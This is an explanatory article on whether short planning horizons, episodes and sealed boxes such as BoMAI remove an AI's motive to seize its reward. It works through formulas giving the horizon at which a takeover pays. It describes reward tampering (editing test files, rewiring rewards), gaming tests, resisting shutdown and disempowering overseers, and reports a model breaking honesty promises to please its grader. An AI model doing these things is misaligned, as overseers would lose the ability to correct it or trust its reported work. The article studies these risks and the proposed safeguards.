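# Short Planning Horizons, Episodes and Sealed Boxes as Limits on an AI's Motive to Seize Its Reward

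## What is the motive to protect a reward, and what makes an agent short-sighted?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The score is a number called the reward, and training makes the system more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high score. The method has produced programs that beat people at chess and Go, and developers now use it on the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some AI safety researchers worry that a very capable system could come to aim at the score itself, which would give it a reason to take control of whatever delivers the score and to stop people from interfering. One proposed safeguard is to keep the system short-sighted, so that only reward in the near future affects its choices.

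### Rewards, episodes and discounting

Suppose a robot tidies an office. Every hour, a program uses a ceiling camera to score the floor between 0 (a mess) and 1 (spotless), and the office manager can correct the score. At first the robot has no information about which movements raise the score. Over many days it builds a world-model, a learned account of how its actions lead to its observations and reward, and it increasingly picks the actions that score well.

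Each working day is an episode, which is a bounded run of interaction. Training adds up the rewards from an episode and uses the total to judge the robot's actions in it. The robot's total for the day is the sum of eight hourly scores. The staff then mess up the room again, and the next day starts afresh. A game of chess can be an episode, and so can one conversation between a chatbot and a user, as Carlsmith notes in *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power.

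The camera, the scoring program, the manager and the memory that stores the number make up the reward channel, the whole path by which reward reaches the agent. The manager is also one of the robot's overseers, the people who can correct it, retrain it, shut it down or change its reward.

Plenty of tasks have no natural end. For these, designers usually weight each reward by how soon it comes, using a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so the agent maximises

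R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

If the reward is a steady 1 per step, this sum is 1/(1−γ), which gives a rough effective horizon of 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when it is 0.99. A reward delayed by fifty steps keeps about 60 per cent of its weight when γ is 0.99 and about half of one per cent when it is 0.9. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

An agent's horizon is the stretch of future time whose rewards count in its choices. Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, while an agent that values only the current episode gives full weight to rewards until the episode ends and none to those after it. A myopic agent chooses only by consequences within a short horizon, such as one step or one episode. In the reference entry on myopia at the forum LessWrong, Dakara and abramdemski describe a perfectly myopic agent as one that works solely on its current query or task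 and does not try to influence what comes later. They list "reduced instrumental incentives" among its properties, meaning that it has fewer reasons to gather resources or influence for later use. This is why myopia interests people who work on safety.

### From valuing reward to controlling people

The argument for the danger starts from an ambiguity in what a reward means. When people send a large reward, they mean that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent has to work out what. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) point out in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that it could be the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this hypothesis.

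*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's article for general readers in The Conversation, illustrates this with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses, that reward follows the number on the box or that it follows the number the camera reads. A sufficiently advanced agent would find it worthwhile to test them if the test risked little reward. It could put a piece of paper with another number on it between the box and the lens. The reward would then match the paper, ruling out the first hypothesis, and the agent would work from then on to maximise the number the camera reads. The tidying robot could make the same discovery with a photograph of a clean floor.

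After that, anything that might disturb the camera threatens the agent's reward. Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans". People can interfere deliberately, and a manager who finds the photograph will take it down and may well switch the robot off. The agent therefore has a reason to control such people, purely as a means of protecting its reward and without any malice. The reward-protection motive is a reward-maximiser's reason to secure its reward channel against interference, if need be by disempowering its overseers.

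In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that when people give an advanced system the objective of maximising its reward and at some point withhold reward, the system has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. They have the same concern about all agents that plan over long periods, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. They think safety tests would probably miss this tendency in sufficiently capable agents of this type, and propose barring developers from building them.

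This argument rests on several assumptions that are open to doubt. The agent must have no strong built-in conviction that the box is what matters, and it must be able to run the experiment without losing much. It must also be capable of winning a contest with people, since a motive it can't act on does little harm. Finally, the argument assumes that the agent cares about the distant future. In the magic-box story, the agent tries to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 "forevermore", and there is always some remaining risk that more energy could reduce. An agent that needs the camera to see a 1 only until five o'clock this afternoon has much less reason to fortify it. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider myopia as a possible remedy, alongside others such as imitation learning and risk aversion, though they have concerns about all of them.

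### Small tampering and large

Suppose developers reward a coding assistant when its program passes a set of tests. The assistant might write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The tests then run as designed but fail to capture what the developers wanted, which researchers usually call gaming the reward. The assistant might instead open the test file and change it so that any program passes. This is reward tampering, because the assistant raises its recorded reward by interfering with the reward channel instead of doing the task.

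Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, but usage varies elsewhere. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses "wireheading" for manipulation of the measurement process and treats it as one kind of reward hacking. According to that paper, the distinction matters for remedies because a more carefully designed reward can fix gaming, whereas tampering calls for designs that prevent the agent from gaining control of its reward signal.

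Everitt and colleagues also offer a test for when tampering serves an agent's goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the agent's observed reward. The planning horizon affects the second condition, because an increase that comes after the horizon ends does not affect the agent's choices.

Editing a test file takes seconds, the score comes back within minutes, and the edit has to survive only until then. An agent that values nothing past the current episode has much the same reason to do it as one that values the next century. Disempowering overseers is usually slow and might fail, and it takes effort that could have earned reward in the meantime. Most of its benefit comes from preventing interference over a long future.

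Whether a short-sighted agent has a motive to protect its reward depends on how long people take to notice tampering. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that is meant to work out which of two things it should collect, rocks or diamonds. It discovers that rewriting its reward function, and then avoiding correction, would earn it a higher reward. Avoiding correction only matters if somebody would otherwise fix the reward function before the agent's horizon ends. If a developer reviews the test files every Friday, an agent that tampers with them can ignore her if its horizon ends on Monday evening, but with a horizon of ten years it has a motive to stop her from undoing the changes.

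A short horizon might remove most of the motive to disempower people and leave petty cheating untouched, at least as long as seizing control would take too long or sacrifice too much to be worthwhile within the episode. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a simple model to derive a threshold for the discount factor γ above which an agent gains more from a takeover than it loses.

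### Four meanings of "horizon"

People who write about AI use "horizon" for at least four quantities, and a system can be high on one and low on another. For example, a firm might use an AI agent to rewrite its payroll software in a single two-hour session.

The agent's horizon, as defined above, is how much future reward it values. Suppose this agent values reward in the current session but no later reward.

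How far ahead an agent can plan depends on its ability. It may correctly predict that a rounding shortcut in the code will cause trouble at the end of the tax year, eleven months away. If nobody checks for the shortcut during the session, the prediction doesn't affect its reward, so the agent has no reason to act on it. "Short-sighted" is a slightly misleading word for such an agent, since it may see the distant future clearly but give it no weight.

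*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, defines an agent's "50%-time horizon" as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The payroll job might take an engineer three weeks even though the agent finishes it in a morning. METR's figure therefore tracks how large a job AI can complete, and doesn't directly measure how far into the future an AI values anything.

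The length of a training episode, here perhaps two hours, is a property of the training process. Myopic training reinforces an action only by rewards within a short period like this, and it may or may not produce a myopic agent. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes could in principle learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time.

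The payroll agent can therefore look far ahead and work on long tasks, but it values only near-term outcomes. Developers might aim for a different combination. If a company wants a model to maximise the company's profit over the next year, training it on many year-long episodes would take far too long. The company could instead reward the model after a short period, according to how well its behaviour seems to serve long-term profit. Carlsmith observes that this might succeed in making the model value outcomes well beyond its episodes, or it might teach the model to please the short-term assessor.

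Lengthening the episode also changes what a reward-maximiser can gain within it. Carlsmith notes that if episodes last a month, a model that wants only reward on the episode would have an incentive to support efforts to seize the reward process if those efforts pay off within the month. Such a model would still have a far shorter horizon than one that wants reward forever.

### Systems that do not aim at reward

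All of this assumes an agent that values reward, which training does not necessarily produce. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is the classic statement of this point. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, because reward works by strengthening the patterns of thought and action that came before it.

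His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active just before it, and those are about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training, but its training has never reinforced pressing the button for its own sake. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons, and then less rubbish would reach the bin.

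Turner argues that selecting for systems that get high reward does not especially favour systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward. If reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects too. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it.

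The argument seems right as a warning against treating reward-seeking as true by definition, but it shows less about any particular system. Turner allows that agents may value reward weakly, and says he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Such a model may well have the concept of reward before it receives its first score, which training could then strengthen. Indifference to reward does not make the button safe either. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that the AI would probably want control of it anyway, to keep its values from changing in ways it would not endorse. A short horizon for reward would not remove this motive, because the AI would be protecting its goals rather than seeking reward.

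Evidence from 2026 suggests that some systems come to track reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all. They define "reward-seeking" as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores it, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They altered those beliefs in versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken from a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Following a grader's preferences is very different from seizing the grader, and the measure does not distinguish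 models that value reward for itself from those that seek it for some further end. But the results make agents that value reward a realistic case, and the length of the planning horizon matters for such agents.

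## How does the gain from seizing the reward change with the horizon?

An agent that takes control of its reward gives up some reward now for safer or larger rewards later. The further ahead it values reward, the better this exchange looks. Saklakov's model of the choice is very simple, so its assumptions are easy to see and change.

### A takeover that always succeeds

In the model, an agent under human control earns a reward of r on every step, but each step also carries a probability p that its overseers shut it down permanently, after which it earns nothing. The agent can instead take over. It then loses a one-off amount C and earns nothing on the step it spends taking over, but from the next step onwards it earns r forever and nobody can shut it down. Because the agent faces the same choice on every step, waiting never helps, so it only has to compare taking over now with never taking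 over.

After t steps, an agent that stays under control is still running with probability (1−p)^t. It can therefore expect r + γ(1−p)r + γ²(1−p)²r + …, which adds up to r/(1−γ(1−p)). Taking over is worth −C + γr + γ²r + …, or −C + γr/(1−γ). The gain from takeover is the difference between the two:

gain = (−C + γr/(1−γ)) − r/(1−γ(1−p))

Suppose the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step. With γ at 0.99, a takeover brings 99r before subtracting C and staying under control brings 50.25r, so the gain is 48.75r − C. The agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape its overseers. With γ at 0.9, a takeover brings 9r and staying brings 9.17r, so the gain is −0.17r − C, which is negative even if C is zero.

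The table applies the same formula to a wider range of discount factors, still with p at 0.01.

| γ | Effective horizon | Value of staying under control | Value of a free takeover | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1.98r | 1r | none |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 9.17r | 9r | none |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 16.81r | 19r | 2.19r |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 50.25r | 99r | 48.75r |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90.99r | 999r | 908r |

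Staying under control is worth at most r/p, here 100r, because the overseers will eventually shut the agent down. The value of a takeover has no such limit, so for very far-sighted agents it is worth almost any sacrifice.

To find where a free takeover starts to pay, set both C and the gain to zero. Then γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ(1−p)), and multiplying out gives

(1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0

The only solution below 1 is γ = (1−√p)/(1−p), which simplifies to 1/(1+√p) because 1−p equals (1−√p)(1+√p). When p is 0.01, the break-even discount factor is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and the effective horizon, 1 + 1/√p, is 11 steps. Saklakov proves that the gain rises steadily with γ, so a takeover that loses the agent nothing is worthwhile exactly when γ is above the threshold. Any loss from the takeover raises the threshold.

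Eleven steps is far fewer than the 100 or so that an agent under control can expect to run before somebody shuts it down, because the risk of shutdown accumulates. The chance that the overseers have shut the agent down by step t is roughly pt, so the reward it expects to lose over a horizon of H steps grows roughly with pH². A free takeover gives up only one step's reward, and pH² reaches 1 when H is 1/√p, which is 10 steps here.

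Overseers who rarely shut agents down give them less reason to take over. If the chance of shutdown at each step, p, is 1 in 10,000, the break-even horizon is 101 steps, and if p is zero, the agent has nothing to gain. But p also depends on what people expect the agent to do. Saklakov models the overseers as players in a game and argues that they have reason to shut the agent down first if they think it would gain from a takeover. An agent that anticipates this faces a higher p, which gives it more reason to take over. If p is 10 per cent, the break-even horizon is about four steps.

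### Time, failure and a larger reward

The figure of 11 steps comes from a model in which a takeover takes one step and never fails, so it isn't an estimate for a real system. Taking control from people who object is more likely to be a long project that could go wrong. Saklakov notes in a footnote that the analysis becomes more complex if waiting would make a takeover easier or more likely to succeed, and he leaves that possibility out.

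To add time and risk to the formula, suppose a takeover needs k steps without reward, succeeds with probability q, and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. Its value is then qγ^k r/(1−γ), before subtracting any other losses. With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, a takeover that is sure to succeed is worthwhile if it takes no more than 68 steps, and a one-step takeover is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than about 51 per cent. If the overseers can still shut the agent down during the attempt, the 68-step limit falls to 34. An agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps would not start a 100-step takeover, even if it was sure to succeed.

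The model also assumes that the agent earns the same r per step before and after takeover, so all it gains is protection from shutdown. This makes takeover look less attractive than it might be. In the magic-box story, the agent also gets a higher reward, because it can make the camera read 1 whatever the state of the world. If seizing the reward channel doubled the reward per step, the break-even discount factor for a free one-step takeover would drop from 0.909 to about 0.495, an effective horizon of two steps.

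### Slow and quick routes within one episode

The role of time is somewhat easier to see in an episode of fixed length than under discounting. The following example is simplified and is not a published result.

An episode lasts T steps, and the agent gives full weight to every reward within it. Honest work earns r per step, or rT in total. A takeover uses up k steps in which the agent earns nothing, and it succeeds with probability q. Success brings the maximum reward of 1 on each of the remaining T−k steps, and failure brings nothing. The takeover has an expected value of q(T−k), so it pays when

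q(T−k) > rT, which means T > qk/(q−r)

This only works if q is greater than r. Otherwise takeover never pays, however long the episode lasts.

Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step and a takeover succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The threshold is then 19k, or 19 times the number of steps the takeover needs. A takeover that needs 1,000 steps yields more expected reward than honest work only in episodes of more than 19,000 steps, while one that needs a single step does so in any episode of more than 19. If each step lasts a minute, these thresholds are about thirteen days and 19 minutes. For the tidying robot, an eight-hour episode would remove the gain from any takeover that needs more than about 25 minutes.

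The k steps need not involve overpowering anyone. For a coding assistant that edits its own test file, k might be 1 and q might be close to 1. A short episode therefore blocks routes to the reward that take a lot of time and effort, but does very little to prevent quick tampering.

The threshold also falls as agents become more capable. If a system needs 1,000 steps to take over and succeeds 91 per cent of the time, and honest work earns 0.9, its threshold is 91,000 steps. If its successor needs only 100 steps and succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 1,100. The same 10,000-step episode that would have restrained the older system gives the newer one a reason to take over.

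Greater ability can also raise the threshold, because a better agent earns more from honest work. If the newer system earned 0.98 per step from honest work, its threshold would rise to 9,900 steps, and at 0.99 or above it would never gain from takeover. This is somewhat reassuring for tasks that an agent can do almost perfectly. But on a hard task where honest work earns only 0.5 per step, the same system would gain from takeover in any episode longer than about 202 steps.

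The illustration leaves out the chance that overseers shut down an honest agent, which would make takeover more attractive. It also assumes that nobody revises the rewards after the episode ends.

### Tampering that costs nothing

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers an agent with an action, REWIRE, that permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward it could otherwise earn on a step. He proves that an agent that maximises its discounted reward will choose REWIRE whenever it can, for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the horizon seems to make no difference.

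If rewiring gives a constant reward of R* at every step and the highest honest reward is Rmax, rewiring brings a total of R*/(1−γ) and honest behaviour brings at most Rmax/(1−γ). Both totals contain the factor 1/(1−γ), so the comparison depends only on R* and Rmax.

The factor cancels because rewiring takes no time. REWIRE is a single action that always works, loses no reward and gives the higher reward from the step on which the agent takes it. In the episode illustration, this would mean k = 0 and q = 1, which gives a threshold of zero steps. If the rewiring step instead gave no reward and the higher reward began on the next step, rewiring would be worth γR*/(1−γ). The assumption that R* is more than twice Rmax would then guarantee a gain only for agents with γ of at least one half. The proof is consistent with a horizon threshold, and it covers the case where the threshold is zero.

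Nayebi treats shutdown similarly. An agent that switches itself off gets zero reward from then on, so an optimal agent declines whenever continuing is worth more. Declining also requires no investment, so even an agent with a very short horizon would do it. A short horizon discourages an agent from investing in resistance, but gives it no reason to obey a shutdown request it can ignore.

Nayebi aims to show that no single reward can reliably make an agent corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown. He proposes giving the agent five separate objectives instead, with obedience weighted most heavily and the ordinary task least. The horizon matters here too, because many later rewards could together outweigh the penalty for one unsafe action. He notes that a larger weight on obedience can secure his guarantee over many steps only if γ is below one half, an effective horizon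 of less than two steps. For longer horizons, designers would also need to limit the size of the rewards.

### Tampering that has a price

A short horizon doesn't deter quick tampering, so designers might try to make tampering less worthwhile. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent also has three artificial needs, loosely modelled on drives like hunger, that grow over time. It earns extra reward by relieving them, up to a fixed maximum per episode. In some runs, Metoyer added an action that resets all the needs at once. Using this action is reward tampering because it changes an input to the reward function.

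He calculated the best policy on a simplified version of the grid. When tampering carries no penalty, the best policy presses the reset once or twice and still reaches the goal. Tampering adds only 0.012 to the total reward when the needs grow slowly and 0.048 when they grow faster. A penalty above 0.0114 per press is enough to stop it in the slow case, and a penalty above 0.035 is enough in the faster one. This is what we would expect from Saklakov's cost threshold, since an optimal agent tampers only while the gain exceeds the penalty.

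Agents that learned by trial and error behaved quite differently. Metoyer trained 20 of these agents at each price, in the setting where the needs grow slowly, with γ at 0.99.

| Price per press | Agents that learned the task | Agents that still pressed at least once per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

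All 20 agents learned the task when there was no reset to press. Metoyer had predicted that the agents would keep tampering and failing at a penalty of 0.1, so they recovered at a smaller penalty than he expected. He did not test penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the results don't show exactly where the change happens.

When tampering was free, the agents that failed collected less than half the reward available from the best task-solving routes, so they were not choosing tampering because it earned the most reward. Their choices stayed close to random, and they pressed the reset on about 6 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for a completely random agent. Easy relief seems to have kept them from ever learning the task. A learning agent can therefore go wrong in ways that an argument about an optimal agent's gains may not cover.

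Metoyer also shortened the horizon in an experiment without the reset. Some agents had learned to drop the key and grab it again repeatedly, because each pick-up relieved a need. This games the reward rather than tampering with it, but it is similarly quick. He lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95, which cut the effective horizon from 100 steps to 20, and predicted that at most two agents in ten would keep the habit. Seven did, the same number as before. Dropping and grabbing the key takes only two steps, so it fits easily within a horizon of 20.

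A modest penalty worked where a shorter horizon did not, but it is unusually easy to apply in the grid world, because the program detects every press and subtracts the penalty automatically. Overseers of a real system would first have to notice the tampering, and an agent that controlled its reward channel might be able to cancel the penalty.

### What theorems about power-seeking prove

Saklakov and Nayebi each write a takeover or rewiring action into the model by hand. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked more generally whether agents with a wide range of goals would tend to seek power. Turner later argued that training need not produce agents that aim at reward.

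They study optimal policies, meaning the best possible behaviour for a given reward function and discount factor, in environments with a finite number of states. They define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the outset, which the agent can't influence. The average is over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total into reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept the reward there. A state where the agent can either stay permanently or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

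The theorems concern what holds for "most" reward functions, in a technical sense. Any reward function can be reshuffled by changing which states get which of its rewards. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of all its reshuffled versions favour the tendency as oppose it.

When γ is 0 and the rewards of different states are independent draws from the same distribution, an agent at a fork is just as likely to prefer the branch with few options as the branch with many. The extra options don't attract it because they affect only later rewards, which it ignores.

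Turner and colleagues prove that, for γ strictly between 0 and 1, more reward functions favour the branch with more options if it contains an exact copy of the smaller branch plus something else worthwhile. Even a very short-sighted agent will therefore tend to favour power in such an environment, though the tendency can be slight. They describe this symmetry requirement as hard to satisfy.

Their results for more ordinary environments apply when γ is 1. The agent then maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so temporary losses do not matter. They prove that such agents tend not to end up permanently in any given state, including shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the display freezes on one "game over" screen when a ghost catches the player, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive,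 including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

A discount factor γ slightly below 1 is the most important case for a real far-sighted agent. Turner and colleagues show that power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly gains power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They do not prove that an optimal agent would take that action. In one of their examples, a move leads to a state with more power (3/4 rather than 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is near 1.

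These theorems support the general link between horizon and power-seeking, but they don't give a threshold. Saklakov claims more than they prove. He states, without any condition on γ, that for almost all reward functions an optimal agent will prevent its own shutdown, yet by his own formula an agent with γ at 0.9 and p at 0.01 stays under control. "Most" in the theorems also has a technical sense that guarantees only half of the reshuffled reward functions, well short of almost all. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

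### The case for and against myopia

The horizon matters to Cohen and colleagues' argument for a different reason, which is that they assume the agent loses little by testing what determines its reward. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview about the 2022 paper, Cohen explains that this assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time that matters to it. He concludes that "a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way".

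Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that controlling the camera would earn it 1 per step. If testing this takes ten steps without reward, the agent loses 9 and gains an expected 0.05 for each remaining step, so the test is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than 190 steps. A short horizon gives less protection if the agent doesn't need the test. A language model that has read about cameras, scores and test files might work out the answer without using any steps of its episode.

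The 2022 argument also assumes that an advanced agent with a rich enough range of actions could probably take control despite resistance. In the episode illustration, this means a high q. The assumption does not determine k, the time a takeover needs, so with a short enough horizon, a takeover could still gain the agent no extra reward on average, even if it were almost certain to succeed.

Cohen also argues that an agent with a long horizon would risk being caught and shut down if it only hacked into its own computer and changed a few lines of code, so this would be a poor way to get the maximum reward forever. It would do better to wait until it could tamper as part of a plan that also stops people from intervening. An agent with a short horizon has no such reason to wait. Suppose an instant edit raises its reward from 0.9 to 1 per step, and the overseers discover the edit after 50 steps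 and shut the agent down. The edit earns at most 50, which is more than honest work would earn in any episode of up to 55 steps, but less than it would earn in a longer one. Short-sighted agents may therefore tamper more readily than far-sighted ones, but also more openly, which would give overseers a chance to notice the problem while they can still correct it.

The main drawback of myopia as a remedy is that people often want agents that plan ahead. Cohen told Hear This Idea that reinforcement learning is the branch of AI designed for choosing actions in pursuit of a long-term goal, when imitating a human isn't enough. An agent that values only its next five rewards is much less useful for this. He notes that developers already use some myopic reinforcement learning, but he is unsure whether everyone will keep to it or some will build agents that plan over the very long term. Developers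 who want longer episodes without the motive for takeover need another way to make outside power useless to the agent, such as sealing it in a room until the episode ends.

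## Can a sealed room make outside power useless to the agent?

A short episode deters a takeover only while taking over is slow or unreliable, so a more capable agent may need a shorter episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose a way around this problem, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2020. BoMAI is boxed, meaning that physical barriers or the lack of a data connection seal it off from the outside world while an episode runs.

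The idea of confining a powerful AI is older than BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues credit the "oracle AI" of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), which acts on the world only by answering questions. Confinement limits what an oracle can do, but an oracle with goals outside its box might still pursue them through its answers. BoMAI adds an objective that ignores everything after the door opens. Cohen describes the design's origins in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a forum thread offering prizes for criticism of it. He set out to build an oracle, then realized that it needed a box and that the same arrangement would suit an ordinary reinforcement learner.

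### The room and its rules

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door, and a human operator sits inside. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator replies by typing text and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave the room while the door is shut.

The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the program completes the episode by giving every remaining step a reward of 0 and an empty reply. Each episode also has a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

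Within these rules, the agent chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward in the current episode. At step j of an episode with m steps, it maximises the expected value of

r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m)

The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as an argument or a research plan. For simpler tasks, an automatic scorer could replace the operator.

An ordinary locked room would leak, so Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass cell inside two nested concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass, another between the concrete layers, and a metal cage to block radio waves. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. He types by blocking laser beams that cross the cell. If air gets into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues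 consider the danger to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's, and the cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

Even this room might let a little information out, so the aim is to cap the number of bits that can escape during an episode. The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass cell. Cohen and colleagues suggest damping the vibrations and masking what remains with random noise, but they do not work out the detailed engineering.

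### What outside power is worth

Cohen and colleagues work out what the agent has reason to influence by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each event to the events it directly affects. An agent gains from steering an event only if a chain of arrows leads from its action to that event and then to a reward it cares about.

In BoMAI's diagram, the agent's text affects the state of the room, including what the operator thinks, and the state of the room affects the reward. Arrows connect the room with the outside world only between episodes, when the operator can leave and return. A message during Monday's episode can therefore change the outside world and, through it, Tuesday's rewards, but it can't change Monday's rewards by that route. The agent counts only Monday's rewards during that episode, so it has no reason to cause any particular change outside.

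Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists, even though it never observes that world directly. The argument allows for this, but it requires the agent's world-model to agree with the diagram, and the agent has to learn that model from experience.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, or 60 in total. After 40 steps the agent has earned 24. It could now try to talk the operator into leaving to start a project that would put the agent in charge of its own reward. If he opens the door, the agent earns nothing for the remaining 60 steps, so it loses 36 units and ends the episode with 24 instead of 60. The project might succeed that same evening and deliver the maximum reward for a thousand years, but all of that reward would come in later episodes, so it can't make up for the loss in this one.

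In the earlier example without a box, a successful takeover brought the maximum reward for the rest of the episode. BoMAI receives 0 reward for the rest of the episode once the door opens, whether or not a takeover succeeds, so it gains nothing from a faster or more reliable takeover. A week in the room gives the agent no more use for outside power than an hour would, though it does give the agent more time to try to influence the operator.

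BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, so it has no motive to avoid affecting it. If the agent includes a harmful plan in its last answer and the operator carries it out after the episode has ended normally, the agent's reward is unchanged. The algorithm chooses arbitrarily between plans with the same expected reward, so its objective neither favours the harmful plan nor rules it out.

### Why the design needs both parts

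Without the room, the short horizon does not remove the motive for a fast takeover. If the same agent has an internet connection and a 95 per cent chance of seizing its reward channel in 10 steps, the attempt is worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, compared with 60 for honest work.

The room also fails if the agent values later episodes. Opening the door after 40 steps still loses the agent 36 units, but a successful takeover would raise the reward from 0.6 to 1 per step from then on. That is a gain of 40 units in every later episode, so the first one would more than make up for the loss. If the agent expects 20 later episodes, even a 5 per cent chance of success gives an expected gain of 40 units, as long as failure leaves its future rewards unchanged.

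An agent that values later episodes could also avoid losing current reward by finishing the episode and relying on the operator to carry out its plan afterwards. If adding the plan to an ordinary answer didn't reduce the agent's current reward, any weight on later rewards would make it worthwhile. Ordinary discounting is therefore not enough for a boxed agent, because the agent must give no weight to rewards after the episode ends.

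An extended version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), applies similar reasoning to AI safety via debate. In this proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who wins. Either system could gain by seizing power and settling the debate in its own favour. Cohen and colleagues would put both debaters and the judge in one sealed room, and make both debaters lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

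### Learning from a human mentor

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, and some of these could be disastrous. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen says that the automatic exploration methods he had considered were unsafe because of their insatiable curiosity. An agent using one would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't a strange way to earn reward. BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is not the operator. In some episodes the mentor chooses every action and the agent learns from what happens. In the rest, the agent chooses the actions and aims only at reward.

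Before each episode, the agent estimates how much it would learn if the mentor took over, both about how the world works and about how the mentor behaves. The chance that the mentor takes over is proportional to this estimate, up to a maximum of 1.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of a mentor episode, p, shrinks towards zero. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. It expects to learn an amount at least proportional to p from a mentor episode. Because a mentor episode happens with probability p, the average amount learned per episode is at least proportional to p². The sum of p² over all episodes must therefore be finite, which is possible only if p approaches zero.

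This result does not guarantee that the agent will eventually stop needing the mentor. If p were 1 in the first episode, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, the squares would add up to about 1.64. The agent would still call on the mentor forever, though only about 14 times in the first million episodes. The sum of the squares could also be enormous, because the limit that Cohen and colleagues prove is higher when the agent initially gives the truth a lower probability. They suggest that in practice people could dismiss the mentor once satisfied with the agent's performance, but the agent would then no longer be guaranteed to keep improving.

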